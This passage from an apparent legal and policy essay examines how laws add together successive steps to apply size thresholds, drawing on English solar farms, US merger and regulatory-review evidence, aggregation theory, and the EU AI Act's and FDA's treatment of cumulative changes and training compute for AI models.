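English solar developers' response to a size threshold is visible without any statistics. Under the Planning Act 2008, a solar farm of more than 50 megawatts (MW) needed consent from a government minister, while a local council could approve a smaller one. Frankham and Alpaca Communications, two consultancies that advise developers, report in *6 months on* (2026) that national consent typically took three to four and a half years, while council approval took 12 to 18 months if the first application succeeded.

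*Solar industry welcomes English planning reforms* (Solar Energy UK, 2024) reports that by December 2024 developers had built or planned 174 solar farms of exactly 49.9 MW in England and had proposed none between 50 MW and 99.9 MW. Solar Energy UK is a trade association that welcomed a higher limit, but other data support its figures. Lloyd and Green, of the property company Savills, counted 1,844 ground-mounted projects from 2010 to 2024 that had permission or were waiting for a decision. Only 12 exceeded 50 MW, and the smallest of those was 138 MW. The gap was wide because the national planning process was expensive even for a farm just over the 50 MW limit, so developers who had to use it built much bigger farms.

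The farms below the limit show signs of shrinking, splitting and relabelling. Shrinking was probably the most common. According to Frankham and Alpaca Communications, a developer whose grid connection could carry 75 MW would often build only 50 MW. The energy minister Lord Hunt told Parliament that many developers were "artificially capping their capacity" (Hansard 2025). No aggregation doctrine would catch this, and none should, because the developer really has built a smaller farm.

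In 2022, Newark and Sherwood District Council faced a possible case of splitting. It received separate applications for two 49.9 MW solar farms on adjoining land. They had the same agent and landowner, and the two applicant companies shared an address. The council asked the Planning Inspectorate whether it should treat the applications separately. In its *Advice to Newark and Sherwood District Council* (2022), the Inspectorate took no position and said it knew of no court decision on the point. It suggested considering whether the farms would operate independently, share a grid connection, have one operator, and be built at the same time by the same contractor. It also noted that they would probably look like a single solar park.

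Several of these questions resemble a dependence test, which a developer could pass by giving each farm its own grid connection. A plan test would have been harder to pass because the farms shared an agent, landowner and address.

Another person who wrote to the Planning Inspectorate suspected relabelling. A developer had declared a solar farm at 49 MW but planned to install 205,656 panels, which would exceed 50 MW if each produced more than about 243 watts. However, panels produce direct current, which must be converted to alternating current for the grid. The law firm Weightmans' *Revised energy national policy statements a boost for solar PV* explains that government policy measures capacity after that conversion, so a farm can have more than 50 MW of panels and still be below the limit. Aggregating steps would not resolve this disagreement, which is about how to measure a single farm.

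The government raised the limit to 100 MW on December 31, 2025. Frankham and Alpaca Communications list seven early projects under the new rule. Two of them, at 55 MW and 60 MW, are sizes nobody had proposed before. The other five are between 98 MW and 100 MW. That looks like a new cluster, although seven projects are too few to be sure and two of the five had started in the national process. The government had foreseen this possibility, and its impact assessment included plans to check for clustering below the new limit, according to Hansard.

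### American mergers after 2001

In 2001 the United States raised the minimum deal size for merger notification from $15 million to $50 million. *Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) used a difference-in-differences design to compare deals between those two figures, which companies no longer had to report, with larger deals, which they still did. An economic downturn or a change of president should affect both groups, so a difference that appears only after 2001 is probably due to the new threshold. Unlike an analysis of bunching, this design can detect a response by companies whose deals are far from the threshold.

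*Stealth consolidation under weakened antitrust laws* (American Economic Association, 2019) covered more than 57,000 mergers over 18 years. After a change in the threshold exempted some deals, investigations of those deals fell to almost zero, while mergers between competitors in that group rose sharply. According to the paper, the change concentrated more than $50 billion of US output over the next ten years.

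Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, accepts that the higher threshold led to more mergers but objects that Wollmann's study cannot show whether they did any harm. Wollmann treated two companies as competitors if they had the same four-digit industry code, and these codes are often far broader than a real market. Two funeral homes in different states, for example, would share a code but not compete for customers. Stapp also suggests that companies may have bought more small targets because doing so had become cheaper and less uncertain, not because they had something to hide.

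The objection about harm is sound, and Wollmann made the same point in the study. The second objection is weaker, because lower filing costs should have encouraged all kinds of small mergers, but almost all of the increase came from mergers between companies in the same industry, the kind most likely to worry the agencies.

Few of these companies needed to split anything, because they bought targets that were already small enough. The American rules would not add together ordinary purchases from different sellers. A rule like Australia's would catch some serial buyers, but not a company that bought its only local competitor and stopped.

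### Dialysis clinics

In his second study, Wollmann looked for harm directly. Kidney patients need dialysis several times a week, so they use a clinic close to home. A local market may consist of two clinics worth $3 million to $5 million each. Medicare sets most of the prices, so clinics compete mainly on quality, and a merger that removes that competition may harm patients' health.

In *How to Get Away with Merger*, Wollmann studied about 4,000 changes of clinic ownership between 1996 and 2017. Companies had to report only around half of them. Wollmann calculated how much each change would raise a standard index of market concentration. The increase equals twice the product of the two firms' market shares in percent. A merger between two of ten equal firms raises the index by 2 × 10 × 10, or 200 points, while a merger between two of three equal firms raises it by about 2,200.

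When reported purchases would have created the most concentrated markets, the FTC made buyers sell clinics in almost 90% of cases. It almost never did so for exempt purchases, even when the buyer gained a monopoly. Other things being equal, exemption reduced the chance of enforcement by about 90%.

Patients' health was stable before the exempt purchases that greatly increased concentration, and got worse soon afterward. Adjusted for how sick the patients were, survival rates fell by 2 percentage points from a base of 86%, and hospitalization rates rose by 4 points from a base of 64%. These figures are much better evidence of harm than the industry codes in the earlier study, though they come from one unusual industry in which companies can rarely compete on price.

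Wollmann also used a model to estimate what would have happened if companies had reported every purchase. The benefits, mostly from lives saved, came to about $2.1 billion, and the extra cost to the government was $10 million. The estimate assumes that the agencies would have treated the exempt purchases as they treated the reported ones. It also leaves out what companies would have spent on filings, but including that probably wouldn't change the conclusion that the benefits exceed the costs. Even if each of the roughly 2,000 exempt purchases had cost $100,000 to report, the total would have been $200 million.

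This evidence has limited bearing on aggregation. When one clinic buys the only other clinic in town, the purchase is a single step, so there is nothing to aggregate it with. A lower threshold would catch it, as would a duty to report purchases in particular industries. California, Oregon, New York and several other states have created such duties for health care. Aggregation could help more with a chain that buys dozens of clinics one by one.

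### Agencies that shape their own rules

Public bodies also respond to thresholds. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA) reviews significant regulations before federal agencies issue them. A 1993 executive order defined these to include regulations likely to have an annual economic effect of at least $100 million. Review takes time, requires an expensive analysis and may force an agency to change its plans.

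*OIRA Avoidance* (2011), an unsigned note in the Harvard Law Review, draws on interviews with two former heads of OIRA, Sally Katzen and Donald Arbuckle. It reports that agencies responded to the $100 million threshold by understating the costs of regulations and by splitting single regulations into parts. Arbuckle considered the Environmental Protection Agency especially good at producing low estimates. These accounts are the recollections of reviewers, who had reason to be suspicious, and the note's own data are consistent with agencies understating costs but do not prove it.

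Nou (2013), in *Agency Self-Insulation Under Presidential Review*, gives a broader explanation. An agency can pursue a policy in several ways, each creating a different amount of work for the agency and the White House. It may choose a less effective one if that makes the White House less likely to overturn the decision. For example, it can publish guidance, which is not legally binding but is harder to review, or submit a poor cost-benefit analysis that reviewers would have to redo. Mendelson and Wiener (2014) likewise list splitting as one of several tactics.

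In *Does White House Regulatory Review Produce a Chilling Effect*, Alex Acs and Charles Cameron tested whether agencies split regulations to avoid review. They counted the regulations that 18 executive agencies and seven independent commissions produced from 1995 to 2010. The commissions made a useful comparison because presidents appointed their members but OIRA did not review their regulations. If agencies did split regulations, those under the heaviest scrutiny should have produced fewer large regulations and more small ones.

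Acs and Cameron found no evidence of this. The George W. Bush administration reviewed agencies such as the Environmental Protection Agency more intensively, but those agencies issued no fewer large regulations as a result. The number of smaller regulations fell overall, which Acs and Cameron attribute to Bush's appointees.

This is a fair test of whether more scrutiny leads to more splitting, but it is less able to detect splitting that happens at a constant rate. If agencies split the same share of regulations every year, whatever the level of scrutiny, the counts would not reveal it. The counts also would not reveal an agency that had always merely lowered its cost estimates, for example from $105 million to $95 million.

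Some agencies have an incentive to combine regulations rather than split them. Nou and Stiglitz found that over two decades agencies increasingly combined several subjects in one regulation. They note that a requirement to repeal two regulations for each new one gives agencies another reason to do so. Agencies benefit from larger regulations when the limit is on the number of regulations, and from smaller ones when it is on the cost of each.

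A plan test would combine the parts of a regulation that an agency had drafted as a whole, but no aggregation test corrects an estimate that is too low. The 1993 order addresses both problems by letting OIRA review a regulation below $100 million if, for instance, it raises new legal or policy issues. OIRA then does not have to prove that the agency split the regulation, although it still has to notice it.

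### What happens when a law adds steps together

All these studies concern thresholds that already existed, or that a government created or moved. Hardly any research measures behavior before and after a government introduces or tightens an aggregation rule. Cash reporting would be an obvious subject for such research, since the United States introduced both of its rules against splitting in the 1980s. Banks still report many suspected cases of structuring, but the number of reports doesn't show how many cases there would be without those rules.

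Australia's new merger rule may provide better evidence. Researchers could check whether serial buyers make fewer purchases, wait until earlier ones fall outside the three-year window, or switch to deals the rule does not cover. But notification was voluntary until 2026, so records of earlier small purchases are probably incomplete, and it will take more than three years to see whether buyers delay purchases until the window has passed.

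Indirect evidence suggests that an aggregation rule will do little if nobody is likely to enforce it. Federal agencies normally have to publish a proposed regulation and invite comments, but they can claim exemptions. In *Agency Avoidance of Rulemaking Procedures*, Connor Raso found that agencies skipped such procedures for more than 90% of regulations when a lawsuit was unlikely, and less often when the threat was greater. The comparison is imperfect, because people are more likely to sue over important regulations, and agencies may follow the full procedure for those anyway.

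## Arguments for and against counting steps together

The Italian contracts show that avoiding a threshold can sometimes do good, so aggregation needs a better defense than the fact that people avoid thresholds. The usual argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A threshold stands in for a level of harm or importance.
2. That level depends on the total.
3. Dividing an act leaves the total unchanged.
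4. The law should therefore treat divided acts like whole ones.

The argument applies well to a developer who builds 120 units in three blocks of 40, because the three blocks add as many cars to the road as a single block of 120 would. But each premise is false in some settings, and the conclusion also does not account for the effort of finding out which steps belong together.

### What the threshold is for

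Some thresholds protect small businesses from costs they cannot easily bear. If a law exempts small building projects for that reason, the relevant size is the firm's. A national company that divides a large estate into small projects is taking an exemption meant for others, so officials have good reason to add its projects together. They have less reason to do so for a family firm that builds a 40-unit block every few years, because the firm is still small after its third block.

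Other thresholds save reviewers' time. Suppose a review costs officials $50,000 and prevents an average of $500 of harm per unit, so it is worthwhile for projects of 100 units or more. A single review of three 40-unit blocks would prevent $60,000 of harm, which justifies the cost. Three separate reviews would cost $150,000 and prevent the same $60,000 of harm. Aggregation is therefore justified under this kind of threshold only if officials can review the whole series at once and can discover that the blocks belong together for less than $10,000.

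A legislature may also have chosen the unit of review deliberately. Congress made the gift tax exemption annual, so counting a gift on December 31 together with one on January 1 would override the limit Congress chose.

### Harms that do not add up

In *Aggregation and Law*, Porat and Posner mostly argue that courts should combine claims more often, but they make an exception for conduct that is "almost negligent". On an economic view, omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution would cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose a precaution costs $100 and would prevent $90 of expected harm. Omitting it once leaves society $10 better off. Omitting it ten times causes $900 of expected harm but saves $1,000, so the omissions are not negligent even when counted together.

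This exception covers steps that someone has judged acceptable on their merits, not steps that escaped review only because they were small. Nobody has compared the costs and benefits of the developer's first 40 units, so there is no finding that they were worthwhile.

Harm can also occur all at once, when a total crosses a critical level. *Slices and Lumps* (Fennell, 2019) gives the example of a bridge, which is worthless if one section is missing. The survival of a species likewise depends on staying above a critical level. Suppose a species needs 60% of a forest, and four landowners each clear 12%. The species survives the first three clearings, which leave 64%, but dies out after the fourth, which leaves 52%. A reviewer who looked at the first three clearings separately would have found no extinction, so here the total matters even more than the argument for aggregation assumes.

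Some harms come mostly from the first step. A first road through a wilderness may do more damage than the next three together. Adding up the roads would then trigger a review after most of the damage was done, and a lower threshold would work better than aggregation.

Adding steps together is easier to accept in some criminal cases. For example, repeated small drug imports can amount to the more serious offense of importing a large quantity. But a court has to establish that each step took place and how large it was. In *United States v. Shonubi*, which Porat and Posner describe, officers at a New York airport caught a man with 427.4 grams of heroin. The trial judge found that he had made seven other smuggling trips, assumed he carried the same amount each time, and multiplied by eight. The total of about 3.4 kilograms put him in a much higher sentencing band. An appeals court set the decision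 aside twice.

### Steps that teach something

Dividing an act can also reduce the total harm. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a site drains badly, in which case every unit built there will cause $10,000 of flood damage. If the developer builds all 120 units at once, the expected damage is 0.3 × 120 × $10,000, or $360,000. If the developer builds 40 first and stops if the site drains badly, the expected damage is $120,000. Spacing the steps out can also reduce harm, because a river may recover from three small discharges a year apart but not from one large one.

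These gains depend on someone checking the results before the next step and being free to stop. The developer would not learn in time from flood damage that appears only after ten years. Early steps can also make stopping harder, as the court feared in *Thomas v. Peterson*.

Aggregation discourages developers from building cautiously in stages only if it makes staged work more expensive than building everything at once, for example by requiring a new full review at every stage. If the law instead requires one review for 120 units however the developer builds them, building in stages keeps all its practical advantages but no longer brings an exemption. The reviewer could even make approval of the later blocks depend on how the first one drains.

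### The cost of combining

Even if all three premises are true, treating divided acts like whole ones may be too burdensome. Porat and Posner think this best explains why courts usually keep claims apart. Separate categories make the law easier to learn and apply, but using them means ignoring morally relevant information.

One example is a contract in which one side made misleading statements that fell just short of fraud and later committed a breach that fell just short of serious. A court that combines the two has to answer three questions instead of two, because it must also decide whether they are bad enough together. With three acts there are seven questions, and with ten there are 1,023, one for each act alone and one for each combination. The problem mostly disappears when the steps share a unit such as dollars or tons, because a single sum is enough. Aggregation therefore takes little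 work under merger and cash rules, but much more when a court has to compare a misleading statement with a late delivery.

Some philosophers would say that such different wrongs cannot be measured on a common scale. Porat and Posner reply that the division of law into claims reflects institutional needs rather than deep differences between values, so the objection is another point about administrative burden. They also note that juries already weigh unlike considerations under broad legal standards. They conclude that courts should at least be consistent, and suggest more tentatively that courts should aggregate whenever the burden is small.

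Alon Cohen, in *Implementing Aggregation in Law* (2013), objects that this leaves courts without a clear method. In a hospital case that Porat and Posner discuss, a patient has a leg injury worth 100 and a heart injury worth 500, and the probability that the hospital wrongly caused each one is 40%. The chance that it caused at least one is 64%, so a court that aggregates will hold it liable but must still decide how much to award. The probability-weighted average of the possible harms is 240. Cohen proposes awarding the median, which is 100, because it is more likely than not that the hospital caused at least that much harm, but not that it caused 500 or more.

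Cohen's rule applies only to uncertain facts in civil suits for damages, but the law of thresholds has a similar gap. Deciding to count three blocks together does not settle whether the developer owes a review of all 120 units or only the last 40.

### Rules and standards

Aggregation tests differ in how much they settle before anyone acts. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) uses this difference to distinguish rules, whose content is fixed in advance, from standards, whose content a court or agency determines afterward. Rules usually cost more to create than standards but less to use, both for people deciding what to do and for the officials who later judge their conduct. People are more likely to follow a rule if they can find out cheaply what it requires.

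Suppose a rule costs $1 million to write and $10 per case to apply, while a standard costs $100,000 to write and $1,000 per case. The rule becomes cheaper overall after about 909 cases. American practice roughly fits this pattern. Banks file millions of cash reports a year under an automatic rule, while the government has rarely sought penalties under the general ban on devices for avoiding merger notification.

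Kaplow also separates the choice between rules and standards from how complicated a law is. Section 382, which adds up changes in a company's ownership, is a complicated rule that a company may need an expert to apply, while "independent utility" is a standard stated in two words.

A comparison of costs is incomplete if people redesign their conduct to fit the rule. David Weisbach made this point about tax in *Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999). According to Levmore's *Double Blind Lawmaking and Other Comments on Formalism in the Tax Law* (1999), Weisbach argued that the government first publishes a rule and taxpayers then design transactions around it. A gap that affected few people when Congress wrote the rule may soon affect many. Vague standards against abuse are therefore a sensible backstop in tax law.

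If few buyers naturally wait seven months between asset purchases, the 180-day rule will miss little at first, but it will miss far more once lawyers advise clients to wait. A standard such as Rule 801.90 makes that advice risky.

Levmore suggests that hiding part of the rule would also deprive people of the advantage of moving second. The government could announce a lower tax rate for assets held for a minimum period between three months and five years, and reveal the exact period only after the tax year ended. Levmore calls the rule "double blind" because the government would also have to choose the period without knowing what taxpayers had done. Anyone who held an asset for five years would be sure to get the lower rate. A building law on this model might require review above an undisclosed number between 80 and 120, which would make it pointless to aim for 99.

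Uncertainty about the limit would make people too cautious. Levmore notes that if driving at 56 miles an hour brings a huge fine, uncertain drivers may slow to 45. Builders unsure of the limit might likewise stop at 80 units when a town needs houses. Levmore also allows that if hiding information does more harm than good, perhaps adapting to a known limit was never very harmful. The English solar farms are evidence against that, since developers left usable grid capacity idle for years to stay below the limit.

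Standards have critics within tax law too. In *The substantive canons of tax law*, Choi objects that the usual tests for abuse weigh many facts about the taxpayer but ignore the statute they relied on. Some judges consider the statute anyway, which makes the results inconsistent. Choi would treat the doctrines as presumptions about a statute's meaning that its text or purpose could rebut. A court might then presume that related steps count together, but accept the two gifts around New Year because the exemption is annual. The judges in *Liberty Global* would also have had a clearer question to disagree about, although they would still have had to decide what Congress intended.

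### Purpose or a fixed count

A purpose test spares people who divided an act for ordinary reasons, such as the shopkeeper with the insurance limit. Like the plan test, it is weak against careful people, who leave no record of their intentions. The tax scholar Raskolnikov calls using tacit understandings instead of written agreements part of the "darker side of norms". Two companies that have dealt with each other for years may not need to write down that a second sale will follow the first. Edwards's message calling its low price intentional was unusually helpful to the government, and a better-advised buyer would not have sent it.

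Officials can also infer purpose from repetition. Twenty deposits of $9,900 look suspicious, even though one means little. Similarly, stalking is a crime only when the acts are repeated. Porat and Posner suggest that the total harm may justify the punishment, but also that repetition makes an innocent accident less likely. Federal evidence rules allow prosecutors to use a defendant's other acts to prove intent, a plan or the absence of a mistake, though not to show bad character.

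Repeated steps are good evidence of evasion only if an innocent motive would not produce the same pattern. A shopkeeper whose insurance covers only a limited amount of cash may make the same deposit each time the cash nears that limit, so the twentieth deposit adds almost no evidence to the first. The IRS seized honest shopkeepers' money partly because it overlooked this.

Automatic aggregation avoids questions about motive and lets people work out their legal position in advance. But it can also combine unrelated acts, as under the Australian merger rule, and it benefits anyone able to wait until the aggregation period ends, usually a large company with good lawyers.

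The choice between a fixed count and a purpose test should depend mainly on the consequences of joining the steps. If the only result is a form or a review, an innocent person loses some time and money when a mistake is made, and a fixed count is usually better. If the result is prison or forfeiture, the state should have to prove purpose. American law on cash and mergers combines the two methods, but it still doesn't catch large totals that people reach slowly and without any wish to evade.

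### Certainty and the freedom to arrange one's affairs

The oldest objection to aggregation is that people should be able to rely on the law as written. The Supreme Court accepted in *Gregory v. Helvering* that people may arrange their affairs to pay less tax. If officials can later treat three lawful steps as one unlawful act, nobody can be sure what a statute allows, and officials may use this power unevenly.

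One reply is that people are free to choose what they do, but not how the law counts it. A developer who wants 120 units but stops at 99 to stay exempt gives up 21 units, while one who builds all 120 in three parts gives up none and still claims the exemption. This is a good answer to deliberate splitting, but not to the objection of someone who divided the work for another reason and had no idea that the parts would be counted together.

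A safe harbor gives certainty to people who need to know the outcome in advance. Section 302(b)(2) provides one for share buybacks, and a shareholder who falls outside it can still argue for the same treatment on the facts. Levmore compares this to an airline that guarantees a seat to anyone who checks in 15 minutes before departure but often accepts later passengers. Look-back windows can serve a similar purpose. Porat and Posner add that combining existing claims leaves people better informed than a completely open standard, because the parts are already familiar.

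Scholars also disagree about whether both sides should be able to invoke aggregation. Levmore defends rules that let the government look past the form of a transaction but hold taxpayers to the form they chose. He argues that the average taxpayer would not accept higher tax rates in exchange for the same privilege. Porat and Posner worry that plaintiffs and prosecutors will combine claims only when it helps them, so they would let defendants demand aggregation too. Joining charges can help a defendant because, if two independent charges are each 95% certain, the chance that both are true is only about 90%.

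Levmore's argument is reasonable for ordinary tax bills, where the cost of symmetry falls on everyone who pays tax. It is less persuasive for criminal charges, because the accused cannot be said to have accepted a worse chance of acquittal in return for a lower tax rate. The objection that counting steps together makes the law less certain is also strongest in criminal cases and in fields where officials refuse to give advance advice, as FTC staff do under Rule 801.90. It is much weaker when the worst outcome is a review that the applicant may well pass.

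### A builder who runs short of money

Suppose a builder wants 120 units on an empty site, in a town that requires review above 100. The bank will lend only enough for 40, so the builder starts three blocks 20 months apart and sells each one to pay for the next. Each block would make a profit on its own. The builder has never thought about the review threshold, but a drawing in the loan file shows all 120 units.

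The dependence test supports two answers. Each block has independent utility, so a court that relied on that idea would treat them as three projects, much as the court in *Taxpayers Watchdog* treated the first section of the subway as its own project. But the builder cannot start the second block without the money from the first, so on a literal reading of "could not proceed without", the blocks are connected, though only financially. Treating them as separate is more sensible for environmental review, since otherwise everything a business built by reinvesting its profits would count as a single project with no end.

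Under the plan test, the drawing is enough to count the blocks together, at least if courts look for an intended result. A strict binding commitment test would count them separately, because the builder has not promised anyone that they will build the second and third.

The purpose test separates them too, since the builder would have chosen the same phases if the town had no threshold. But if the bank offered to finance the remaining 80 units together after the first block sold well, and the builder still asked for only 40, officials would have reason to ask why.

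Automatic aggregation with a three-year window can let a project avoid review only because its flats sold slowly. Suppose a developer builds 120 flats in three blocks, and slow sales delay the third block until 40 months after the first. Officials count only 80 flats and do not require a review. If the flats had sold fast enough for all three blocks to start within the window, officials would have counted all 120, even though the finished buildings would be the same.

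Under a baseline test, all 120 units count because the site once had none, even if the builder sold the last plot to someone else. But the review comes only before the third block, when 80 units are already standing. The plan test would have required the review before the first block, when the builder could still have moved the road or chosen another site. It might also have made a builder with little money pay to study 80 units that were never built.

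The builder has done nothing wrong and should not face a penalty. The town still ends up with 120 units, which affect its roads and drains in the same way whatever the reason for the phases. A reasonable law would therefore require the builder to disclose the full drawing at the start, let the first two blocks proceed with a brief check that they leave room to change the third, and require a full review of the whole site before the total passes 100. This would give up some early influence over the design but avoid burdening the builder over plans that may come to nothing.

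### The five tests compared

| Test | Evidence needed | Typical over-aggregation | Typical under-aggregation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependence | How the works function and what each is worth alone | Separate ventures linked only by money | Two useful phases of one scheme |
| Plan | Drawings, contracts, loan files and messages | Later steps that people hoped for but may never take | A series that people improvise or never write down |
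| Purpose | Proof of why someone divided the act | An honest routine that looks like evasion | A large total reached for innocent reasons, or by someone who kept quiet |
| Automatic aggregation | Dated records of each person's steps | Unrelated steps by the same person | Steps outside the window or by different people |
| Total change from a baseline | A reliable record of the earlier state | A small late step charged with everyone else's growth | Growth from before the baseline date |

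## How AI rules count successive changes to a model

After releasing an AI system, developers usually retrain it on newer data, adjust its settings or connect it to other software, sometimes every few weeks. Each update may be too small to need a review, but after a year the system may behave quite differently from the version that was assessed. Some AI rules address this by adding up the computation used to train a model, while others compare the changed system with an earlier version.

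### Substantial modification in the European Union

The EU's AI Act sets strict rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants or serves as a safety component in a medical device. Before selling one, the provider, usually the company that developed it, must carry out a conformity assessment to establish whether the system meets the act's requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight.

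A "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines the term as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. A company that substantially modifies someone else's system becomes its provider and takes on a provider's duties.

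The definition refers to "a change" and contains no rule for adding up several, but it can still cover a series in some cases. Suppose a provider has committed to at least 90% accuracy, the system starts at 95%, and each update lowers accuracy by one point. The sixth update brings it to 89% and affects compliance, although it is no bigger than the first five. Many of the act's requirements are not numerical, however, so a provider who compares each version only with the one before may never find the update at which compliance changed.

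*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, suggests that regulators could, as a backstop, require periodic checks on whether a series of small updates, none substantial alone, has together become a substantial modification. CERRE would weigh these checks against the extra work for companies, and it generally wants routine updates to stay outside the rule. Apple, Microsoft and Booking.com, CERRE members that contributed to the project, would benefit from that approach. The proposal is still good evidence that the act currently has no clear cumulative test.

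A new assessment may also be less burdensome than it sounds. CERRE notes that under the EU's general guidance on product rules, a company does not have to repeat tests on parts of a product that a modification doesn't affect. If the same approach applies to AI, a company whose updates are counted together would often have to retest only what had changed since the first assessment.

One of CERRE's examples is a hiring tool that a retailer periodically retrains on the latest twelve months of applications. Each retraining may slightly change the tool's accuracy for some groups of applicants. The retailer might also use settings the vendor provides to change the weights in the scoring formula or lower the cut-off for the shortlist. None of these changes adds a new function, but any of them could affect who gets an interview.

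In another example, a hospital uses one company's AI system to estimate patients' risk before surgery and another company's system to raise an alarm if they get worse afterward. The second system uses the first one's estimate to decide how sensitive its alarm should be. If the first company recalibrates its system, the alarm may become less reliable even though nobody has changed the second system. A dependence test would suggest reviewing the two systems together, but the act's definition applies to one system at a time.

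According to CERRE, the act does not appear to require a company that modifies a system to tell the original provider. If several companies have modified it in turn, perhaps none of them knows about all the changes.

These rules do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed them from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and from August 2027 to August 2, 2028 for safety components in regulated products. Systems already on the market by the new dates are exempt until they undergo "significant changes in their designs", but those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their designs do not change.

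The exemption gives providers a reason to keep updates small. A company could release a hiring tool in November 2027 and then improve it every month, treating each improvement as insignificant. The regulation's preamble lets companies sell further units only while the design "remains unchanged", which suggests that the current design should be compared with the one first sold. On that reading, the small improvements would count together, but the regulation gives no method for deciding when the total is significant.

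### Changes approved in advance

A change that the provider planned and assessed at the start is not a substantial modification. The European Commission's online text of *Article 43* applies this rule to systems that keep learning after release, if the provider determined the changes in advance. The Commission's *Recital 128* also requires the provider to have assessed those changes in the original conformity assessment.

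Tax law treats a plan as a reason to join the steps, but here it is a reason not to review each step separately, because the reviewer has already considered them together. The builder in the earlier example would be treated much the same way if they submitted the drawing of all 120 units before starting. CERRE points out that providers can choose how broadly to define the first assessment. A broad assessment takes more work but leaves more room for later updates.

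American medical device law has a more detailed version. Since December 2022, the law has allowed the FDA to approve a predetermined change control plan together with a device. The manufacturer may then make the changes the plan describes without filing again, as long as it follows the plan.

FDA's guidance on these plans for AI devices, finalized in December 2024, calls for three parts. The first describes the changes the manufacturer intends to make. The second sets out how it will develop, test and release each change, including the results a new version must achieve. The third assesses benefits and risks, and should cover each change separately, the effect of one change on another, and the collective impact of them all. FDA can therefore review the combined impact before the manufacturer makes any of the changes.

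The protection depends on how the plan measures performance. Suppose an AI device detects 95% of brain bleeds, and the plan uses a moving baseline that lets each update lower the detection rate by up to one percentage point from the previous version. After ten updates, the rate could fall to 85% without breaking the plan. A fixed baseline that required every version to detect at least 94% would prevent this.

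Advance approval suits a device with one task better than a general-purpose model. A manufacturer can list the scanners on which it may later train a brain-scan device, but the developer of a chatbot can't list everything people will do with it. CERRE points out that systems built on general-purpose models also usually have no initial conformity assessment, so there is no assessed version to compare later versions with.

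### Adding up training compute

For general-purpose models, the law relies heavily on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The AI Act presumes that a model is among the most capable, and so poses "systemic risk", if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations. Its provider must then notify the Commission, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. These duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine providers for breaches since August 2026.

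The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as beginning with its large pre-training run, the main stage of training, in which it learns from a huge body of data. Any further development by the provider, before or after release, counts as part of the same model.

Suppose a provider uses 8 × 10²⁴ operations for pre-training and then carries out three rounds of further training of 0.9 × 10²⁴ each. The total is 9.8 × 10²⁴ after the second round and 1.07 × 10²⁵ after the third, which takes the model over the threshold. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that the model will cross the threshold. It does not matter whether the provider planned all three rounds or how far apart they were.

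This rule aggregates steps automatically, without a look-back window. It is also easy to apply, because providers can estimate the operations from their hardware records and add them up. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%. A provider whose model crosses the threshold without being especially capable can argue that the presumption is wrong, which limits over-aggregation.

Providers must include in the total the computing used to generate private synthetic training data, even examples they later discard. They may leave out failed experiments and the training of a "parent" model whose outputs they use to train a smaller one, a method called distillation. If the parent took 3 × 10²⁵ operations and the smaller model took 6 × 10²⁴, the smaller one is below the threshold, although it may have many of the parent's abilities. The Commission can still designate such a model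 as a systemic risk.

Changes that involve no training add nothing to the training compute total, no matter how many a developer makes. CERRE lists several such changes that can give a system new capabilities, including external tools, new instructions and software that lets a model work through long tasks on its own.

Once a model has crossed 10²⁵ FLOP, its provider must assess its risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before important decisions. Further training does not trigger a second threshold. In principle, continuous assessment covers small updates better than a threshold would, because no update is too small to count, but the provider decides how closely to examine each one.

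### When another company modifies the model

The Commission treats outside companies differently from a model's original provider. Many of them fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further for a particular purpose, and it would make little sense to give them all a provider's full duties. Under the 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies another's model becomes the provider of the modified version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the compute used to train the original model.

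If the company cannot find or estimate the original figure, it uses one third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for others. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the limit in 2025, but thought more might as companies spent more on them.

Suppose the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, so the limit is 1 × 10²⁵. A company fine-tunes it in four rounds of 4 × 10²⁴ each.

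| Round | This round as a share of the original | All rounds so far as a share of the original | Over one third if counted separately? | Over one third if added up? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13% | 13% | No | No |
| 2 | 13% | 27% | No | No |
| 3 | 13% | 40% | No | Yes |
| 4 | 13% | 53% | No | Yes |

The guidelines do not settle which reading is right, because they refer to the compute used for "the modification" and contain no rule on successive rounds. They also leave unclear which version is the "original model". By the fourth round, the company is training a version that already includes its earlier changes. If that version counts as the original, its training took 4.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and the fourth round used less than 10% of that amount.

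The better reading is probably to add up one company's rounds of training and compare the total with the model it first received. The European Commission chose one third because it expected that much training to change a model significantly, and four short rounds could do this as well as one long one. The figure is also only an indication, so the Commission could treat the company as a provider based on how the model actually changed. But the guidelines are not binding, and no court has ruled on the question. Under the Commission's *General FAQ*, modifiers become providers only in "exceptional circumstances", which gives a company little reason to add up its own rounds.

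Adding up one company's rounds of training would not help if several companies each did one round. The first company might fine-tune a model with 30% of the original compute and pass it to a second, which uses another 30%. Neither company has exceeded the one-third threshold, but together they have used 60% of the original compute. American merger rules have the same gap for purchases from different sellers.

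The one-third limit may also let a model cross the 10²⁵ threshold without a notification. Suppose a model was trained with 8 × 10²⁴ operations and an outside company adds 2.5 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.05 × 10²⁵, which would require a notification if the original provider had done all the training. But the outside company has added only 31% of the original compute, so it is not a provider under the indicative test. Apparently, neither company would have to notify the Commission, unless the Commission set aside the one-third figure or itself designated the model.

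It may be hard to decide who did the training. A customer can often fine-tune a model through the original provider's online service without holding a copy. The Commission suggests that control over the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, may be an important factor. Such training might therefore count toward the original provider's total.

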